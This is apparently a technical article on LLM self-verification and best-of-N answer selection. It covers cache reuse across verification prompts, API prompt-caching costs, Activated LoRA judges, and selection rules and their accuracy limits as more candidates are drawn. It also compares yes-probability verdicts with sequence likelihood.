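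Anwar and Keshvadi measured the effect of sharing by sending both engines 4,096-token prompts and varying how much of each prompt was a common beginning, from none to 95%. Over that range, peak cache memory use fell from 89% to 42% on vLLM and from 87% to 27% on SGLang. They also calculated that memory could hold at most 15 such requests at once without sharing, and at most 139 if the prompts have 90% of their text in common. The fresh prompts in the example above share 86% of their text.

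The same experiments cast doubt on the idea that SGLang's finer matching makes it much faster. Under default settings with 8,192-token prompts, the median wait for a first token was 64 times longer on vLLM. However, SGLang also split long prompts into chunks and processed them alongside ongoing generation, which vLLM did not do by default on that hardware. Turning this on in vLLM removed 78% of the throughput gap where that gap was largest. With 90% or more of the text shared, where finer matching should help most, vLLM was faster at default settings. The versions tested were old, and vLLM has since changed its default. For self-verification, having prompts that share their beginning probably matters more than the choice of engine.

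### What breaks reuse

Changing the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, prevents reuse of everything after the change. If the model wrote the candidates as "a helpful programmer" and now judges them as "a strict reviewer", the two prompts differ almost from the first token. The verification prompts can still share text with one another, but not with the conversations that produced the candidates. A timestamp or a label such as "Candidate 7 of 32" at the top prevents that sharing too, because it makes every prompt different from the start.

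Placing the candidate before the task in each verification prompt has the same effect. The model then processes the 2,500-token task 32 times, and the total returns to about 93,000 tokens. Alikhani and colleagues give a similar example with retrieved documents. If the cache holds a system prompt followed by documents A, B and C, a request with the system prompt followed by D, A and B can reuse only the system prompt, even though the engine has stored values for A and B.

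Less of the cache can be reused if the model's reasoning is removed after it answers. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Context Language Models* that some chat templates, the rules that turn a conversation into a single text, remove earlier reasoning before the next turn. The default template of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, does this. Suppose the model reasons for 2,000 tokens, writes a 400-token answer and is then asked a 20-token verification question. The cache holds the task, the reasoning and the answer, but the new prompt contains only the task, the answer and the question. The two match only up to the point where the reasoning began, so the model has to process the answer again along with the question, which makes 420 tokens instead of 20.

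Shao and colleagues propose keeping the stored values for the text that follows a deletion, even though those values still reflect the deleted text. This cut server computation by 35% compared with ordinary SGLang, with no loss of performance on their tasks. But it is an approximation, and they didn't test whether it changes yes probabilities. A judge using those values might be more likely to agree with the deleted reasoning.

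Even converting tokens to text and back can break a match, because the result may be a different sequence of tokens, as Anwar and Keshvadi point out. A model might write "Netflix" as two tokens, "Net" and "flix", while the tokeniser turns the same word in a prompt into one. Passing on the original token numbers instead of the text avoids this.

Some newer models combine attention with recurrent layers, which compress the text so far into a fixed-size summary and overwrite it at each token. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Marconi* that an engine can't roll this summary back to an earlier point. To reuse the computation for the task in fresh prompts, the engine must have saved the summary exactly where the task ends. Saving one every few tokens would quickly fill the memory, so their caching system, also called Marconi, keeps it only where prompts branch and where the model stopped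 writing. Fresh prompts and appended questions need the summary at these points.

### Caching on commercial interfaces

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer prefix caching, which they call prompt caching. The table gives their terms as of November 2026, taken from OpenAI's developer guide and Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. Prices are multiples of the normal price for input tokens.

| | OpenAI (GPT-5.6 and later) | Anthropic |
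|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens on the newest models, up to 4,096 on some older ones |
| Writing to the cache | 1.25 for 30 minutes, 2.5 for 12 hours | 1.25 for 5 minutes, 2 for 1 hour |
| Reading from the cache | 0.1, or 0.05 on some models | 0.1, 0.05 or 0.025, depending on the model |

A short problem like Tim's is below every minimum length for caching, so caching saves nothing unless the prompt also has long shared instructions. For the 2,500-token task with fresh prompts, the total cost with caching equals that of 24,315 ordinary input tokens, or 26% of the cost without caching. This includes one cache write, 31 reads at a tenth of the ordinary price, and the candidates and questions at full price. At the lowest read price, 0.025 times the ordinary price, the total would fall to 20%. Most of the remaining cost is for the candidates, which no discount covers.

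These savings depend on marking where the shared text ends. By default, OpenAI saves the prompt up to the end of the latest message. If a single message contains the task, the candidate and the question, each request saves a different text and no request can reuse another's. The user then pays the cache-writing price for all 93,440 tokens, 25% more than without caching. The program can avoid this by putting the task in its own block and placing a cache marker after it. Anthropic warns of the same mistake.

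If the user appends the question, both services read the earlier input from the cache but treat the candidate, which is the model's latest reply, as new text. The user therefore pays for both the candidate and the question, which together come to more than 640 tokens.

Sending all the verdict requests at once can also lose the discount. At Anthropic, a cache entry becomes available only once the first response has started, so it's better to send one request, wait for its response to begin, and then send the other 31. OpenAI keeps entries on individual machines, and when traffic exceeds about 15 requests per minute, some requests may go to machines that don't have them.

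Switching off reasoning for the verdict, as GPT-6 Sol requires, is another likely cause of cache misses. It can change the hidden instructions at the start of the prompt, which prevents reuse of the computation for everything after them. For supported models from GPT-6 onwards, OpenAI lets developers avoid this by appending the change in reasoning effort to the conversation, which leaves the earlier text intact. Anthropic's models usually have to process the conversation again when the reasoning settings change, and some also have to reprocess the system prompt.

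Requesting log-probabilities for the verdict shouldn't conflict with caching in principle, because the model computes the last position anyway. Log-probabilities for the prompt's own tokens, needed to calculate a candidate's sequence likelihood afterwards, are harder to get because they require an output at every position, and the cache contains only keys and values. An engine that skips the cached positions can't return log-probabilities for them unless it saved the outputs separately. Neither company's caching guide says whether requesting log-probabilities turns caching off, but both services report the number of cached tokens with each response, so a developer can find out with two test requests.

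### Judges with a fine-tuned adapter

A developer may want to train the judge while leaving the model that writes the candidates unchanged. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) does this with few computing resources. It keeps the original weights and adds a small trained correction, called an adapter. For example, where the original model computes keys with a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses W + Δ, where Δ is the correction. The adapter changes the keys and values of every token, including those of the task and the candidate, so the judge can't use the cache that the original model built.

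Activated LoRA, which Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Activated LoRA*, applies the correction only from a chosen point in the text:

- before the verification question: key = x · W
- from the question onwards: key = x · (W + Δ)

Here x is the layer's input for the token, and queries and values follow the same rule. The computation for everything before the question is identical to the original model's, so the adapter can reuse that model's cache unchanged. A short sequence of tokens marks where the engine switches the adapter on.

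One of the adapters that Greenewald and colleagues trained rates the original model's answers with a digit from 0 to 9, which stands for a confidence between 5% and 95%. Its digits differed from the target digits by 0.49 on average, compared with 0.50 for an ordinary LoRA adapter, so the two learned the targets about equally well. The targets were themselves confidence estimates from another method, so these averages don't measure how often either adapter recognises a wrong answer.

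On seven other tasks, with four models each, ordinary LoRA beat Activated LoRA by 0.6 points on average, and the median difference was zero. Individual results varied widely. On a Hindi task, one model reached 86% with ordinary LoRA but only 35% with Activated LoRA. The restriction may be a disadvantage, because an ordinary adapter can also adjust how the model represents the task and the candidate. Activated LoRA sometimes needs a larger correction matrix to do as well.

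The gain in speed is much clearer. In tests with seven models of up to 14 billion parameters, the original model wrote a 256-token answer and an adapter then wrote a 16-token evaluation. With Activated LoRA, the evaluation was two to seven times faster for 250-token prompts and, on most models, over 20 times faster for the longest prompts. Li and colleagues later built the method into vLLM and tested models with up to 123 billion parameters. With 65,000-token prompts, evaluation was up to 58 times faster overall and the first token arrived over 100 times sooner. They used random adapters, so these tests measured speed but not accuracy. The advantage shrank when requests arrived so fast that the cache overflowed.

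Activated LoRA would help less with choosing among many candidates than these figures suggest. At 1,024-token prompts, Li and colleagues found that Activated LoRA took 84% of its input from the cache and ordinary LoRA took none. But with 32 candidates for one task, an ordinary LoRA judge can reuse its own cached copy of the task after the first verdict. In the example, it would process 15,940 tokens, against 640 (plus the short activation sequence) for Activated LoRA. That is about 25 times as many, compared with 146 times if the ordinary judge reused nothing.

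An ordinary adapter can also reuse the original model's cache, although that cache differs somewhat from the one the adapter would compute itself. Rajput tried this on Qwen3-1.7B with two adapters, one trained for mathematics and one for questions about supplied documents. The original model processed all of the prompt except the last token, and the adapter processed the rest. On 500 GSM8K problems, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 49.8%. A second mathematics adapter, trained from a different random start, lost only 0.8 points, too little to distinguish from chance. On the document questions, F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was unaffected at 700 tokens but dropped by 6.6 points at 2,000 tokens and 4.5 at 8,000.

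In return, the wait for the first token at 8,000 tokens fell from 486 to 30 milliseconds, not counting the one-off 417 milliseconds to build the shared cache. Sharing the cache saved little memory, because the software kept a separate copy of the shared text for each adapter. Both adapters were trained to answer questions, so the loss in accuracy for a judge could be larger or smaller. Letting the adapter process more of the prompt didn't reliably reduce the loss. Measured accuracy was lower when the adapter processed the whole question instead of just the last token, though the difference was within the margin of error.

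## From scores to a chosen answer, and what happens as more candidates are drawn

Once every candidate has a score, a program needs a rule for choosing an answer. Best-of-N is one such rule. Other rules can choose a different answer from the same scores, and drawing more candidates affects them differently.

### Four selection rules

Suppose the model attempts Tim's problem six times, and the judge gives these (invented) yes probabilities:

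| Candidate | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $42 | 0.62 |
| 2 | $42 | 0.40 |
| 3 | $34 (correct) | 0.85 |
| 4 | $42 | 0.38 |
| 5 | $36 | 0.91 |
| 6 | $34 (correct) | 0.70 |

A majority vote ignores the scores and returns $42. The following rules use them, with s(i) for the score of candidate i and t for a threshold that the user sets:

- highest score: return the candidate with the largest s(i)
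- weighted vote: return the final answer a with the largest W(a) = sum of s(i) over all candidates that reach a
- resampling: draw candidates one at a time and return the first with s(i) ≥ t
- abstention: draw all the candidates, return the one with the largest s(i) if it is at least t, and otherwise return nothing

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest score | $36 |
| Weighted vote | $34, with 1.55 against 1.40 for $42 and 0.91 for $36 |
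| Resampling, t = 0.8 | $34, after three draws |
| Resampling, t = 0.6 | $42, after one draw |
| Abstention, t = 0.8 | $36 |
| Abstention, t = 0.95 | No answer |

The highest-score rule fails because a wrong answer got the top score. The weighted vote picks the right answer because its two fairly high scores add up to more than the wrong answer's single very high score. Resampling at 0.8 gets it right partly by luck, since it would have returned $36 if candidate 5 had come before candidate 3.

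Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the weighted vote with picking the highest-scoring solution on GSM8K, using 96 solutions per problem and a trained judge. The weighted vote's error rate was about one percentage point lower. After the vote chose a final answer, their system returned the highest-scoring solution that reached it. Voting requires the program to recognise when two final answers are the same, which is easy for whole numbers but hard for essays or computer code.

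Cobbe and colleagues tried a compromise, a majority vote among only the top-ranked candidates. With 100 candidates, voting among the top three to five worked best. In the example, the top three answers are $36, $34 and $34, so this rule also returns the correct answer, $34.

Declining to answer makes sense when a wrong answer is worse than none. The best system from Uesato and colleagues had an error rate of 12.7%, which fell to 2.7% when it could decline 30% of the questions.

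### How accurate the accepted candidates are

Resampling returns a random draw from the candidates that the judge accepts, so its accuracy is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, known as the precision. Let p be the share of all candidates that are correct, and let TPR and FPR be the true-positive and false-positive rates. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability p · TPR, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p) · FPR. Therefore:

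precision = p · TPR ÷ (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, use this formula and also give the average number of draws until the judge accepts one, which is 1 ÷ (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR). The table applies both formulas to a judge that accepts 90% of correct candidates:

| | p = 20%, FPR = 0.3 | p = 2%, FPR = 0.3 | p = 2%, FPR = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
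| Correct and accepted, per 1,000 | 180 | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong and accepted, per 1,000 | 240 | 294 | 29 |
| Precision | 43% | 6% | 38% |
| Average draws | 2.4 | 3.2 | 21 |

The same judge is far less useful on the harder problem, because there are many more wrong candidates for it to accept. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by TPR ÷ FPR, which is 3 in the first two columns, so odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, and odds of 1 to 49 become 3 to 49.

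On hard problems, it is therefore better to reduce false positives first. If the judge in the middle column accepted every correct candidate, precision would rise only from 5.8% to 6.4%. Cutting its false-positive rate to a tenth of the current value would raise precision to 38%, but the user would then have to draw 21 candidates on average before the judge accepted one.

The ratio can be lower than 3 in practice. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight language models on Llama-3.1-70B's solutions to competition mathematics problems. On average, the judges accepted 93% of the correct solutions and 51% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.8.

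Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the improvement over unfiltered candidates the verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − p

It is 23 percentage points in the first column of the table, 4 in the second and 36 in the third. A judge that accepts right and wrong candidates equally often has a gain of zero, no matter how many it accepts.

Verifier gain assumes unlimited resampling, so Lu and colleagues checked whether it predicts the improvement from a realistic number of attempts. They tested every pairing of solver and judge among 12 models, including each model with itself. The solver tried each problem until the judge accepted a solution, up to ten times. If the judge rejected all ten, they kept the last one. The predicted gains matched the measured ones much more closely with ten attempts than with three. A developer can therefore compare judges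 from a single round of verdicts, without running the resampling procedure. In these experiments, models gained least from judging their own solutions.

Like the coverage formula, the precision formula applies to a single problem, and pooling the candidates from a whole benchmark can overstate the accuracy of resampling. For the earlier model that succeeds 40% of the time on half the problems and never on the rest, and a judge with the rates in the first column, the pooled precision is 43%. But resampling returns one answer per problem, and its accuracy is 67% on the solvable half and zero on the other, or 33% overall. The pooled figure is too high because the solvable problems supply more of the accepted candidates.

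### A limit that more attempts do not raise

In practice the user sets a maximum of N attempts, and the judge may reject them all. Iyengar derives the chance of returning a correct answer in that case, with A for the probability that the judge accepts a candidate:

success = precision × (1 − (1 − A)^N)

For the first column of the table, A is 0.42. Success rises from 18% with one attempt to 28% with two, 40% with five and just under 43% with ten, then hardly changes. Coverage at ten attempts is 89%, so more than half of the potential gain is lost because the judge accepts wrong answers.

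With one attempt, the success rate is 18% instead of the model's usual 20%, because the judge rejects a tenth of the correct candidates and the user has nothing else to return. Iyengar found a larger loss with an agent that fixes bugs in real software and a judge that scores each fix by the probability it assigns to "yes". With one attempt per bug, returning only fixes that scored at least 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best plan he found used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

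Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the ceiling with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the outputs. They had models write programs for HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, and used the benchmark's own tests to accept or reject each program. They then checked whether the accepted programs were correct with a much larger test suite. In one task, a function had to return only the positive numbers from a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained no decimals.

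Some weaker models could not match GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, with any number of attempts. Even their programs that passed the tests were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, and resampling only produces more programs like these.

Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm from returning a faulty program. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one −c, and no answer 0, then returning an accepted answer is worth q − c(1 − q) on average, where q is the precision. This is positive only if q exceeds c ÷ (1 + c). When c is 4, precision has to exceed 80%, and none of the four models they plotted benefited from more than five attempts per task. At higher values of c, it was sometimes best not to try at all.

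The optimum was low because the share of faulty programs among the accepted ones grew with the number of attempts. Easy tasks drop out early, when their first correct program passes, so later attempts go to the hard tasks, where p is small and precision is therefore low. Attempts at any given task do not get worse.

Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which was higher for weaker models. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which was higher for stronger models, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. These findings can both be true because a strong model writes few wrong programs, but those few tend to be nearly right. For example, if the tests accept every correct program, a model that succeeds 5% of the time and whose wrong programs pass 1.5% of the time will have 22% of its accepted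 programs wrong. For a model that succeeds 90% of the time and whose wrong programs pass 31% of the time, that share is only 3%.

A judge that gives scores has an advantage over a pass-or-fail test because the user can adjust the threshold. Iyengar used 19 reward models, which are trained to score responses, to compare wrong mathematics answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. A threshold chosen for one model's answers is therefore unlikely to suit another's.

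### When the highest score picks the wrong answer

The user could also avoid the threshold and always return the highest-scoring candidate. With few candidates, the result depends on how well the judge separates right from wrong overall. For two candidates, Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy depends only on p and the AUROC:

accuracy of best-of-2 = p² + 2p(1 − p) · AUROC

The first term is the chance that both candidates are correct. In the second, exactly one is correct, and the AUROC is the chance that it scores higher. With larger numbers of candidates, the winner increasingly comes from the very top of the score distribution. Consider an invented judge on a problem where 20% of candidates are correct:

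| Score | Share of all candidates | Correct within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | 1% | 20% |
| 0.70 to 0.99 | 20% | 75% |
| Below 0.70 | 79% | 6% |

Most of the high-scoring candidates are correct, and the AUROC is 0.84 if candidates in the same group count as tied. But one candidate in a hundred gets a near-perfect score, and four out of five of those are wrong. If the program breaks ties at random, accuracy rises and then falls again as N grows:

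| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20% | 31% | 51% | 63% | 64% | 40% | 20% |

With 10 candidates, there is a 90% chance that none of them is in the top group, so the winner usually comes from the reliable middle group. With 1,000 candidates, at least one is almost certain to be in the top group, and the winner is correct only 20% of the time, which is no better than a single attempt. If 75% of the top group had been correct too, accuracy would have levelled off at 75% instead of falling.

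We can see the same thing on the judge's ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. At the strictest threshold the judge accepts nothing, and the curve is normally at the origin, where both rates are zero. Lowering the threshold a little admits only the top-scoring candidates. The slope of the curve near the origin, m, is the ratio of the two rates for those candidates. Dorner and colleagues prove that as N grows, the accuracy of the highest-score rule approaches:

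limit = m · p ÷ (m · p + 1 − p)

This is the precision formula with TPR ÷ FPR measured at the very top of the scores. In the example, the top group contains 1% of the correct candidates and 1% of the wrong ones, so m is 1 and the limit is 20%. If some correct candidates score higher than every wrong one, the curve starts above the origin and accuracy approaches 100%.

Drawing more candidates can lower accuracy only if the curve becomes steeper somewhere as the threshold is lowered. The example's curve does this, with a slope of 1 for the top group and 12 for the middle one. If the curve never becomes steeper, accuracy may still stop rising.

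Resampling with an ever stricter threshold approaches the same limit. For curves that never become steeper, it does at least as well as the highest-score rule for the same average number of draws, because it can stop as soon as a good candidate appears. Dorner and colleagues found this advantage on GSM8K and on 500 competition problems, but it disappeared at higher numbers of draws. With resampling, however, the user can't fix the number of draws in advance or easily run them all at once.

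Trials with few candidates can't reveal the limit, because they provide little information about the slope near the origin. Dorner and colleagues prove that, whatever the results up to a given N, judges with almost identical results up to that N can eventually reach 100% accuracy or fall to zero. When they compared several judges of the same model's answers to one GSM8K question, the judges did almost equally well with up to three candidates and then diverged.

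### Do real scores behave this way?

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes the highest-score rule by comparing the top score among correct candidates with the top score among wrong ones. If a group's scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). The group with the higher mean tends to have the top score when there are few candidates, but the more variable group tends to have it when there are many, because σ is multiplied by a term that grows with n.

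Suppose correct candidates have the higher mean score but wrong ones vary more. Setting the two expected maxima equal gives the approximate number of candidates at which the wrong ones catch up:

n* = exp((μ_correct − μ_wrong)² ÷ (2(σ_wrong − σ_correct)²))

If the log-odds average 2 for correct candidates and 0 for wrong ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 respectively, n* is about 3,000. If the standard deviation for wrong candidates is 1.7 instead, n* drops to about 60. A small change in the spread of the wrong candidates' scores can therefore determine whether drawing 200 candidates is sensible or harmful. The formula gives only the order of magnitude because it ignores how many of the candidates are correct.

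Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score existing collections of 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy rose slowly or levelled off in some settings and fell in others. They also tested a rule that estimates n* from the scores alone and stops sampling once it passes that number. With the reward model for which accuracy fell most often, the rule saved computation and improved accuracy where extra sampling lowered it.

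Cobbe and colleagues had already seen such a decline in 2021. The answers their trained verifier chose improved as the number of candidates rose to 400, then got worse. They suggested that a larger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

How reliable the highest scores are can also depend on the kind of question. Iyengar tested a score that combines many judges, again on Llama-3.1-70B's answers. On competition mathematics, returning the highest-scoring of 4 to 64 candidates gave 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for a random choice among the answers that a judge accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, returning the highest-scoring candidate gave only about 43% accuracy, while a random choice among the answers accepted by a single verdict gave 46–49%.

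These examples use trained judges or combinations of judges, so we can't infer from them how the yes probability behaves at the top of its range when the model hasn't been trained to judge. But the mathematics applies to any score, including a model's verdict on its own answers.

### Two hundred candidates and fifty verdicts each

The strongest evidence for drawing many candidates comes from *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, judged its own answers. The model wrote 200 candidates per question and judged each one up to 50 times. For every verdict, it rewrote the candidate as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and decided whether the final answer was correct. A candidate's score was the share of its verdicts that were favourable. If the three best candidates scored within five percentage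 points of one another and disagreed on the answer, the model compared the leading candidates in pairs.

| Questions | One attempt | Vote over 200 | Self-verification over 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Exam II (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

One problem from AIME, a competition for strong US high-school students, asks for the number of triples of whole numbers that satisfy two equations. Of the 200 candidates, 124 gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. That candidate scored 0.98, while the next-best answer, 6, scored 0.76 and the most popular answer scored 0.36. A weighted vote would have missed the correct answer, because even if the 124 candidates had averaged only 0.01, their total of 1.24 would have exceeded 0.98.

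A threshold of 0.5 would also have accepted the wrong answers 6 and 0, which both scored above it. The method succeeded because the correct candidate scored highest, which is what matters for large N.

Zhao and colleagues also asked whether a larger pool makes the judge's task harder. They looked only at questions that had at least one correct candidate and that voting got wrong. Accuracy on these questions rose as the pool grew, even though more candidates bring more chances to pick a wrong one. Their explanation is that correct solutions vary in quality, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one rigorous enough for the judge to accept consistently. In terms of the ROC curve, the best-scoring correct candidates increasingly outscored the best-scoring wrong ones.

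The table gives results for the complete method, and the verdicts alone did less well. Without the comparisons, self-verification solved 457 of the MATH problems, three fewer than voting. It also solved 125 LiveBench Math questions and seven AIME problems, compared with 135 and eight for the complete method. The comparisons helped most on MATH, where the top three candidates' scores averaged nearly 0.9. When so many candidates score close to the maximum, it is hard to choose among them by score.

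Having the judge rewrite the candidates before judging them also helped. On 120 candidates from an earlier AIME exam, it accepted 7% of the wrong ones with rewriting and 12% without, and it rejected 7% of the correct ones with rewriting and 11% without. On MATH problems the differences were only one or two percentage points. Zhao and colleagues call the rejection of a correct candidate a false positive, the reverse of the usual convention.

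Zhao and colleagues estimate that each verdict on AIME takes 13,000 tokens of output. Giving 200 candidates 50 verdicts each therefore takes 130 million tokens per question, which cost about $650 at the prices of the time. Dropping weak candidates after ten verdicts would reduce this to about $200. Voting needs no verdicts, but it wouldn't have matched the accuracy of choosing by verdict even with more candidates. A vote over 1,000 candidates solved only three of the AIME questions.

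Each result in the table comes from a single run, because repeating the experiment was too expensive. The AIME result is especially uncertain. Suppose self-verification solved the four questions that voting did, plus four more. If the two methods were equally good, all four differences would favour the same method one time in eight. The 22-question lead on LiveBench Reasoning is better evidence. However, self-verification did slightly worse than voting on a set of 44 olympiad questions, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, gained nothing from it on LiveBench Reasoning.

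### Why some searches stall and others keep improving

The ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues found is compatible with the gains that Zhao and colleagues report. Unit tests either pass or fail a program, so all the accepted programs are tied, and drawing more candidates can't raise accuracy above the average precision of the accepted group. Fifty verdicts per candidate give a much finer score, which can place a sound solution above one that merely looks plausible. The ceiling is then the precision among the highest-scoring candidates, which can be far higher than the average precision of all candidates scoring above 0.5.

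But accuracy can also fall as more candidates are drawn. Zhao and colleagues tested no more than 200, and Cobbe and colleagues would have seen only improvement if they had stopped there too. Repeating the verdict makes a score less random, but a wrong candidate that the judge accepts 99% of the time will still score about 0.99 after fifty verdicts. A larger pool is more likely to contain such a candidate.

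In the AIME experiment, 11 of the 15 questions had a correct answer among their 200 candidates. Self-verification missed three of those 11, and no selection rule could have helped with the remaining four. High coverage can be misleading when there are few possible answers. One set of LiveBench puzzles asks for three yes-or-no answers, which allows eight combinations, so 200 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Coverage on these puzzles was 100%, while voting reached 76% and self-verification 92%.

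A developer can choose the rule, the threshold and the number of candidates by testing them on problems with known answers. Iyengar's planning method does this with a small labelled sample, and its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best option on new problems. Every fixed rule he tested, such as always using the strongest model or always requesting the most verdicts, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The sample has to be larger if the developer plans to draw many candidates. The winner among 200 candidates typically comes from the top 0.5% of scores, and a sample of 1,000 labelled candidates contains only about five with scores that high.

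## How well the yes probability separates right answers from wrong ones

The verdict that takes the least compute is a single token with no reasoning before it. Its yes probability usually carries some information about whether a candidate is correct, but the amount varies widely between models and tasks. A judge that does well on a test comparing answers to different questions can still be unable to pick the best of ten answers to one question.

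### The first tests

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The models had been trained only to continue text, not to act as chat assistants. They answered trivia, arithmetic and GSM8K questions, filled in missing words in stories, and wrote short Python programs. Each model then judged its own answers.

At first the yes probabilities were poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. In arithmetic almost all of them were above 50%, for right and wrong answers alike, so a 50% cutoff would have rejected hardly any answers. But the largest model tended to give correct answers higher probabilities, so the probabilities were more useful for ranking answers than for estimating the chance that an answer was right.

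The prompt in these tests contained six fixed examples of judged answers. Using 20 examples from the task itself made the probabilities much better calibrated but barely improved the AUROC. The extra examples therefore help more with setting a cut-off than with picking the best of ten candidates, and they require 20 questions with known answers. For Python programs and GSM8K solutions, the six fixed examples seemed to work better than the 20.

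Listing five sampled answers in the prompt helped less with long answers than with short ones. A likely reason is that it is easy to see when short answers agree, whereas two correct programs may have no lines in common.

Larger models were better judges. Answers with a yes probability above 50% were correct more often than answers in general, and the gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues also had each model judge the others' answers, and the smaller models' answers were easier for every judge to classify. So when a large model judges itself, it is a better judge, but its answers are harder to classify.

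A judge can have a good Brier score without being able to separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the yes probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. If a small model gets 2% of its programs right, a judge that gives every program a yes probability of zero gets an excellent score of 0.02 without telling any of them apart.

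### Comparison with the likelihood of the answer

A verdict requires an extra question, so it should separate right answers from wrong ones better than scores that a user can get without one. The obvious score to compare it with is sequence likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the answer's own tokens. Phalod compared the two on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers difficult school science, and TruthfulQA, which is designed to expose common misconceptions.

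There are two ways to turn likelihood into a score. One adds up the log-probabilities of an option's tokens, and the other divides that sum by the number of tokens. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia, and a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Option | Token probabilities | Summed log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.30 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
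| New South Wales | 0.05, 0.60, 0.99 | −3.52 | −1.17 |

The sum favours Canberra by ten to one. The average slightly favours New South Wales, because "South" and "Wales" are easy to predict once the model has written "New". The two averages are also nearly equal, so they give little indication of how sure the model is.

Phalod had each model choose the option with the highest average and then asked it whether that option was correct. The table gives the AUROC of the three scores:

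| Model | ARC: yes probability | ARC: average | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: yes probability | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.886 | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.667 | 0.593 | 0.742 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.765 | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.548 | 0.611 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.759 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.608 | 0.590 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.525 | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.363 | 0.562 | 0.503 |
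| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.494 | 0.614 | 0.578 |

On the science questions, the yes probability was clearly the best score for three of the five models, but on TruthfulQA the summed likelihood beat it for all five. TinyLlama's verdicts on TruthfulQA were worse than guessing, since a wrong answer outscored a right one in 64% of pairs. Changing the prompt's opening sentence raised Qwen-1.5B's score on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

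Qwen-7B's verdicts would be useful for deciding which science questions to leave unanswered. It got 40% of all the questions wrong, but only 12% of the half with the highest yes probabilities. When the half was chosen by average likelihood instead, it got 36% wrong, and when it was chosen by summed likelihood, 15%. However, the yes probabilities were less accurate as estimates of the true success rate. They missed it by a mean of 24 percentage points, compared with 17 for probabilities based on the average likelihood.

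The comparison with the sum is not entirely fair. Phalod scored the sum on the options that the sum selected, which sometimes differed from the ones the verdict evaluated. When Qwen-7B answered 80% of the science questions, the sum had a lower error rate than the verdict (24% against 27%), despite its lower AUROC. The options selected by the sum were probably right more often to begin with.

The two weakest judges, TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model, also did little better than chance at answering the science questions. Both got 28% right, where guessing among four options gives 25%. The DeepSeek model was trained to reason at length before answering, but here it had to choose without writing anything, so its poor result is weak evidence about how a reasoning model judges the answers it normally gives.

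When the answers are whole solutions rather than short options, summing log-probabilities over tokens can strongly favor the shorter ones. If two solutions to Tim's cable problem have 200 and 300 tokens, and both average a log-probability of −0.1 per token, the shorter one is about 22,000 times as likely, whether or not it is correct. Kadavath and colleagues averaged over tokens for this reason when they tested likelihood as a score.

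### Why AUROC over many questions can mislead

In Phalod's tests, each model gave one answer per question, so every pair of a right and a wrong answer came from two different questions. Best-of-N needs a score that ranks answers to the same question. The following invented judge shows how different the two can be:

| | Correct candidates | Wrong candidates | Top-scoring candidate | Random candidate |
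|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 | 0.95 | Wrong | Right 80% of the time |
| Question B | 0.20 | 0.21, 0.22, 0.23, 0.25 | Wrong | Right 20% of the time |

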